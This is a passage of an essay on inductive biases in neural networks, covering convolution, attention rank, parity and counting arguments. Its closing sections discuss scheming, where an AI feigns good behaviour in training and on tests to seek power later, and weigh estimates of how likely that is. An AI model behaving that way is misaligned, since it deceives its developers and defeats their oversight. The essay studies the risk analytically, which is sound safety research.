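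This result is also expected from the theory of training paths, because the metric depends on the current weights as well as on F. But meta-learned weights, unlike random ones, contain information from many related tasks. All four architectures generalised poorly on problems far from those used in meta-training, and the ones that did well from ordinary starting weights also tended to benefit more from meta-training. The result shows that initial weights can replace much of what an architecture contributes, but not that architectures are interchangeable when training starts from random weights.

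### Locality, weight sharing and the training method

Convolution restricts a network in two ways: each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share their weights. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the effects of these restrictions by testing networks that were local but did not share weights. The local network can compute everything the convolutional one can, and the fully connected network can compute everything the local one can. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training data, with data augmentation. The shallow networks have one convolutional layer, or its local or fully connected equivalent, and the deep ones have eight. All end with two fully connected layers.

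| Type of network | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.05% | 89.79% |
| Local, without weight sharing | 85.86% | 86.07% |
| Fully connected | 78.63% | 63.62% |
| Fully connected, trained with β-LASSO | 85.19% | not tested |

Most of the benefit of convolution comes from locality. Removing weight sharing lowers performance by 1.2 points in the shallow network and 3.7 in the deep one, while removing locality as well lowers it by a further 7.2 and 22.5 points. The total effect of convolution on the same data is thus about 8 points in the shallow network and 26 in the deep one. The effect also depends on the length of training. The gap between the shallow convolutional and fully connected networks was 11.4 points after 400 passes and 8.4 after 4,000.

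β-LASSO, the training method in the last row, adds an ℓ1 penalty to stochastic gradient descent and removes small weights at every step:

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ·sign(θ)), then θⱼ ← 0 wherever |θⱼ| < βλ.

With β = 50, this method closed 78% of the gap between the shallow fully connected and convolutional networks without changing the architecture. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the fully connected network did slightly better than the convolutional one, at 94.07% against 93.38%. The first-layer units had learned to use only some of the pixels within small neighbourhoods.

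The symmetry argument helps explain why an ℓ1 penalty can do this. Rotating the weights leaves their ℓ2 norm unchanged but generally changes their ℓ1 norm, so the penalty makes individual pixels matter. β-LASSO doesn't use the positions of the pixels, and Neyshabur notes that shuffling them the same way in every image would not affect its performance. The method did get some help from data augmentation, which gives the network examples of changes to an image that leave its class the same.

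These results agree with the earlier finding that changing the norm can matter as much as changing the architecture. In the shallow networks, the penalty replaced most of what the wiring had contributed. It is unknown whether the penalty could also close most of the 26-point gap in the deep networks.

### Directions that a ResNet hardly learns

Fully connected networks have a better bias than convolutional networks on some problems. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) constructed a simple task in which two classes lie on two concentric circles. The circles lie in a plane inside a space with many more dimensions, and the other dimensions contain only noise. A fully connected network with one hidden layer learns to separate the circles however the plane is oriented. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network with skip connections,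 rarely does so when the orientation is random.

To explain this, they measured how strongly untrained networks respond to each direction in the input. For an architecture with random weights, let

G = average of ∇ₓf(x)·∇ₓf(x)ᵀ,

where the average is over both weights and inputs. In a fully connected ReLU network, G is a multiple of the identity, so no direction has an advantage. This is the rotation symmetry again. In convolutional networks G is far from uniform. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, had identified pooling layers as a major source of such preferences. A layer that averages over neighbouring positions, for example, largely cancels patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next.

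Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that at the start of training G changes in proportion to GSG, where S = Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ describes how the training inputs vary. They prove versions of this for simple networks with one hidden layer. Because G appears twice, training amplifies differences in the initial response. For example, if the data vary equally along two directions, and G is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, the response along the second changes 10,000 times more slowly. They also conjecture that directions with a weak initial response stay almost unchanged throughout training.

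The circles experiment is consistent with this account. ResNet18 generalised when both axes of the plane were directions with a strong initial response. When the response along one axis was weak, the network fitted the training examples by using noise in other directions.

They then gave CIFAR-10 images artificial labels that depended only on each image's component along one chosen direction. They trained ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network and a vision transformer until each fitted the training set perfectly. Test accuracy fell as the chosen direction became weaker, and it fell sooner for more complicated rules. A perfect training fit doesn't prove that the network could have computed the true rule for every direction, so this experiment rules out limited expressivity as the cause less firmly than the one with nested networks does.

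In another experiment, networks could use either a simple linear cue or the two circles. They used the linear cue when its direction was strong, but relied more on the circles as that direction weakened. A preference for simple functions therefore depends on where in the input the simple pattern lies.

The measured effect was much smaller with natural labels. When Movahedi and colleagues removed half the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet18 reached 73.2% accuracy if they kept the images best aligned with G and 71.8% if they chose at random. With 90% removed, the figures were 54.4% and 52.4%. Natural classes probably differ along many directions at once, so a network that is nearly insensitive to some of them can use the others.

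### Keys and queries in transformers

In a transformer, an attention layer computes how much each position in a text draws on every other position. The score for positions i and j is xⱼᵀMxᵢ, where the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two positions. Transformers represent M as the product W_KᵀW_Q of a key matrix and a query matrix, instead of storing it as one matrix. If both are large enough, their product can equal any M, so factoring M changes the map from weights to functions but not the set of functions the layer can represent.

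Factoring M into keys and queries does affect the result of an ℓ2 penalty. For a given M, the smallest total squared norm of the keys and queries is twice the sum of M's singular values, as for other products of two matrices. Suppose the data alone would give M a singular value s, and the loss rises by ½(σ − s)² if the value is σ instead. A penalty of (λ/2)‖M‖² on a single matrix gives σ = s/(1 + λ). The same penalty on the keys and queries amounts to λσ and gives σ = max(0, s − λ).

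| Singular value that the data favour | Penalty on M itself, λ = 0.5 | Penalty on keys and queries, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |

Penalising the key and query matrices removes the small singular values of their product M, which lowers its rank, whereas penalising M directly shrinks every singular value by the same proportion and removes none. The same reasoning applies to the value and projection matrices of an attention layer, which also form a product.

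Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products, even when training used each example only once. The lower rank could make language models worse, so the preference that the architecture creates is not always useful. The researchers saw advantages in setting the weight decay of attention layers separately from the other layers'.

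The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that attention matrices keep nearly full rank at the default weight decay of 0.1, while a value of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the key-query product. The low-rank preference is therefore weak at default settings. The lower rank may explain why models pretrained with stronger weight decay adapt better to further training. The derivation assumes an ℓ2 penalty inside the loss, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient.

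### Functions that transformers can compute but hardly learn

The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. Transformers can compute parity with some settings of their weights, but they have great difficulty learning it. Older recurrent networks don't have this difficulty.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why parity is hard for transformers through sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For parity, this is every bit in the string. They proved that transformers which compute highly sensitive functions are isolated in parameter space. If the input is long enough, a tiny change to the weights tends to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity, so the minima of the loss at highly sensitive functions are very sharp.

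One simple way to compute parity is to use attention to average the bits of a string, which gives the fraction of ones. With 1,000 bits, strings with 500 and 501 ones have averages of 0.500 and 0.501, and the later layers must give opposite answers for the two. If the weight that multiplies the average is 0.2% too large, 500 ones look like 501 and the answer is wrong. A recurrent network only has to store one bit and flip it whenever the input bit is a one.

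This is a particularly clear case where the map from weights to functions matters more than expressivity. Random weights seldom land near an isolated solution, and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes can't settle in a very sharp minimum. Theories based only on what transformers can express don't predict the difficulty. Theories that limit how much one input bit can influence the output imply that reporting the first bit of a string should also be hard to learn, but transformers learn it easily.

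The difficulty arises when a transformer must answer in a single pass. A transformer that writes down the running parity after each bit avoids it, because each step then depends on only two values. Small details of the architecture also matter. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Chiang and Cholak in which layer normalisation strongly affected whether transformers learned sensitive functions. It also reports that Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea of sensitivity beyond strings of bits in 2025 and found that lower sensitivity was associated with flatter minima and greater robustness.

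### More data and similar accuracy

The 2023 review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* concludes that networks need less built-in bias as data grows. Convolutional networks do well on small image sets, while transformers need much more data but can then achieve state-of-the-art results. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the number of examples needed and doesn't rule out a fully connected network eventually matching a convolutional one. For the regression task above, that would take millions of small images, far more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

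Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process every patch with the same weights, so they keep some of the locality and weight sharing of convolution. Their success therefore doesn't show that data make architecture irrelevant. Comparing them with convolutional networks also leaves out the fully connected network, which did worst in the controlled experiments.

In at least one comparison, architecture also made little difference to what the networks learned, as measured by whether they relied on shape or texture. Image networks often rely more on texture. The test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the share of images on which it names the object with the matching shape, counting only images on which it names one of the two objects. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*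 (2019) reports a shape bias of 23.2% for a convolutional network and 20.2% for a network that uses attention instead of convolution. If convolution caused the preference for texture, one might expect replacing it to change the shape bias more. Changing the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed also affected the shape bias.

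## Does the argument help predict what an AI system learns?

Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system to collect a coin that always lay at the right edge of a video game level. The system learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. Both rules earned the same reward in training, so the inductive bias determined which one the system learned. Moving the coin to random positions in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem.

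Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about a version of this problem that would be much harder to notice. A capable system with a long-term goal of its own might understand that it is in training and behave well to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a system a schemer. Both a schemer and a system with the intended goal could behave well in training, and tests may not distinguish them because a schemer would behave well on tests too. Several researchers have therefore tried to use the inductive bias to predict which of the two training is likely to produce.

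### Counting the ways to behave well

Many of these attempts are counting arguments. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines these as arguments that start from a space containing many more Xs than Ys and conclude that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, one will probably get an X.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers two scenarios because the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood. In one, the result depends heavily on what the system happens to learn early. In the other, training ends in much the same place whatever path it takes, and simplicity matters more. To estimate simplicity, Hubinger counts how many models of each of three kinds would do well in training. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goals built in. There are more ways to rely on a learned description of what people want, since a system can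 refer to that description in different ways. There are even more ways to behave well for the sake of some other long-term goal, because almost any such goal would do.

Carlsmith separates two versions of the argument. In the strict version, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, so more schemers than non-schemers earn it, and other things being equal we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a less precise version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. Carlsmith calls this reasoning "not especially principled" and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods to do long real-world tasks. Carlsmith also warns that comparing numbers of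 goals can mislead if training disfavors schemers, for instance because their extra planning lowers their performance.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any answer to the remaining problems, so on average such functions correctly answer one in 19,999 new problems. Nearly all of them fail on new problems, yet the trained network generalised.

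Limited expressivity doesn't explain this. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good ones in parameter space.

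Belrose and Pope think the argument mistakenly relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, a die has six faces, but if every orientation in space were equally likely, it would sometimes come to rest on a corner. They reject the hazy version of the argument for the same reason and conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

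In the discussion under their post, Hubinger replied that one should count the programs or weight settings that compute functions, not the functions themselves. A program can contain parts that do nothing, and a short rule leaves more room for them. Suppose programs are files of 1,000 bits. If a general rule takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ files contain the rule. If a table of the training answers takes up 500 bits, only 2⁵⁰⁰ files contain the table, even if the remaining bits give every possible set of answers to new problems. The single function given by the rule therefore has 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many files as all the functions that use the table combined. Counting programs thus predicts that learning generalises, and the addition example doesn't refute it.

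This reply defends the method but does not yet establish the conclusion about scheming. Belrose answered that it is an empirical claim that more weight settings compute schemers than well-meaning systems, and that it could easily be false. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. A reviewer of the post added that if simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets, the number of possibilities matters little. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though most possible values are wrong. Steven Byrnes, another participant, regards counting and simplicity as two descriptions of the same thing. On that view, if schemers have a thousand times as many suitable goals as non-schemers, this is equivalent to about ten bits of description length, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

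The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. A network that has memorised its examples fails on new examples of the same kind, so ordinary tests expose it, whereas a schemer would pass them. The success of deep learning on test data is therefore much better evidence against memorising than against scheming.

### Where the map from weights to functions enters

A small model of the coin game shows how much the method of counting matters. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the network move right when

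w₁w₂w₃·c + v

is positive and left when it is negative. In training c is always 1 and the target output is 1.

Suppose first that every weight is either 0 or 1. Eight of the sixteen settings fit. In seven of them v is 1 and at least one of the other weights is 0, so the network always moves right. In the eighth v is 0 and the other weights are all 1, so the network follows the coin. Each rule is a single function, but "move right" has seven times as many weight settings. This preference comes from F. If v multiplied c instead and the product w₁w₂w₃ stood alone, the network could compute the same two rules, but seven settings would follow the coin and only one would always move right.

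Counting programs requires choosing a programming language. In a language that encodes the coin rule in two bits and "move right" in three, random bits produce the coin rule twice as often.

If the weights can vary continuously, gradient flow can train them on the squared error. Training starts with v = 0 and the other three weights equal. Their shared value w changes w² times as fast as v, so 1/w + v stays constant. If w starts at 0.1, training ends with v at 0.999 and the product of the three weights at 0.001. If w starts at 0.9, it ends with v at 0.08 and their product at 0.92.

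| How one chooses between the rules | "Move right" | "Go to the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Count functions | 50% | 50% |
| Count programs in the language above | 33% | 67% |
| Count weight settings | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Gradient flow, w starts at 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient flow, w starts at 0.9 | 0% | 100% |

Gradient flow can give either answer with the same architecture and data. Pakman and colleagues also found that counting and training gave different results in the image networks they measured.

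A preference for functions that many weight settings produce need not be a preference for simple functions. Swapping the roles of the weights in the coin network, for example, reverses its preference. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) makes the same general point with a polynomial of degree four, but a direct count does not support its example. The polynomial's constant term is one weight, its coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴, which makes fifteen weights in all. The only training example is x = 1 with target 1. Skalse claims that the network favours x⁴ over the constant function 1 because more changes to the weights leave x⁴ unchanged. However, each function fixes all five coefficients and so imposes five conditions on the weights. Products of random weights also fall very close to 0 more often than equally close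 to 1, so the constant function has the larger volume of weight settings when the required match is close enough.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) proposes a more specific account of what networks learn, in which deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a composition of small steps that each use only a few inputs. The theoretical model is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, and even approximating it takes exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by other means.

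The best evidence comes from trained networks whose inner workings researchers have analysed. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. Given about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network first memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. By then the network represented the numbers as points on circles and added them by adding angles. Both solutions fit the training data. Furman attributes the change to weight decay, which favours small weights, so in this example that preference helped to select one algorithm over another.

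Olah and colleagues found that a unit for dog heads in the image network InceptionV1 combines the outputs of units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Furman acknowledges that such clear results are rare, but argues that other networks may contain programs that are hard to read, as a computer's software would be for someone who could only measure its transistors. This is possible, but then failing to find a program is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

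To make the hypothesis precise, Furman treats the loss as a composition of two parts. F turns weights into a function, and a simple measure of error compares that function with the data. The error measure is usually convex, and people also use it with polynomials and other models that work less well. Furman therefore concludes that what networks learn easily must depend mostly on F.

Part of this argument can be made exact when the loss is convex in the function. If f is the current function and g fits the data perfectly, the loss at a point a fraction t of the way along the straight line from f to g is at most 1 − t times the loss at f. A network that could move its function straight towards g would therefore get there without the loss ever increasing. Real networks generally can't do this, because at each moment their weights allow the function to change only in certain ways. Furman therefore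 asks which paths through function space F allows, and suggests that programs with shared parts may lie close together and that simple programs may lie on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program in stages instead of searching through all programs.

Two problems remain open. The first is that a program consists of discrete steps while weights vary continuously, so there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another. Furman hopes to address this using degenerate weight settings. For example, a network with units that never activate behaves like a smaller network, so the effective size of a program can vary within one architecture. The second problem is why a local search finds good programs so quickly. Furman says that pointing to F shows where the explanation is needed but doesn't provide it, and that the argument depends on the details of the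 optimiser being secondary. They are not always secondary. In a two-weight network, natural gradient flow removed the preference for sparse solutions that F had produced.

One commenter argued that a network with fixed weights is already a program, always of the same length, so it would be clearer to speak of simple functions than of short programs. Furman answered that training depends on how the network computes its function. Furman is right, because two weight settings that compute the same function can respond at different speeds to the same error. The commenter also doubted that a universal preference for short programs could explain why architecture and data augmentation matter so much in practice.

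Gradient descent also cannot find some short programs in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom function has a short description, but if a network could learn it quickly from examples, training would break modern cryptography. Parity is also hard to learn, because the number of steps needed to find which k of n input bits determine the label grows roughly as nᵏ. One commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the parity of the answers to k simple image problems. Learning stopped at around k = 4, but when the network also received the answers to the separate problems, it could learn with k up to 20. Furman agrees that gradient descent differs from Solomonoff induction in such cases. A short description is not enough to predict that a network will learn a function, because training also needs a path to that function along which the loss falls.

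### From functions to goals

The theorems apply least directly to the systems that concern alignment researchers. In the discussion of Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it needs can generalise at all. Murfet treated why neural networks in particular do so on real data as a separate question. He could cite only results for networks with tanh units, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks on that question, and called them far from a solution.

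Developers first train language models to predict text and then train them further to be helpful or to complete tasks. Hubinger considers scheming unlikely in a model trained only to predict text and worries mainly about the later stage. That stage starts from trained weights, so estimates of volume under random initial weights do not describe it. As in the coin network, features that the model already has may matter more than how many weight settings compute each rule.

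It is also unclear which goals are simple for a network. A schemer can have a very simple goal, but Carlsmith points out that schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer is therefore simpler only in the part that connects one of these concepts to its motivation. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation needed for planning substantially outweighs this advantage. In reply to a similar argument, Byrnes said that anyone who has already assumed a system capable of deception cannot also count the complexity of deception against scheming. His reply answers the objection that few networks could scheme, but not the objection that scheming takes extra computation.

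Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have goals stored separately from the rest of their computation. They think a goal is a convenient summary of behaviour, and that networks learn many habits that depend on the situation. They also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. The results on ReLU networks give this some support, because sharp bends require large weights. But the later layers of a language model take in features computed by earlier layers, and a sign that looks subtle in the text could be a large difference in those features. In the experiments by Movahedi and colleagues, whether a network used a simple pattern depended on how strongly it responded to the direction in which the pattern lay.

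Belrose and Pope also take the commercial success of deep learning as evidence that networks generalise the way people want. One reviewer gave the example of assistants that were trained to follow instructions in English and also follow them in other languages. Another participant answered that developers watch for bad generalisation and change the data until it goes away, as in the coin game. The success therefore reflects developers' corrections as well as the network's bias, and developers can correct only the failures they notice.
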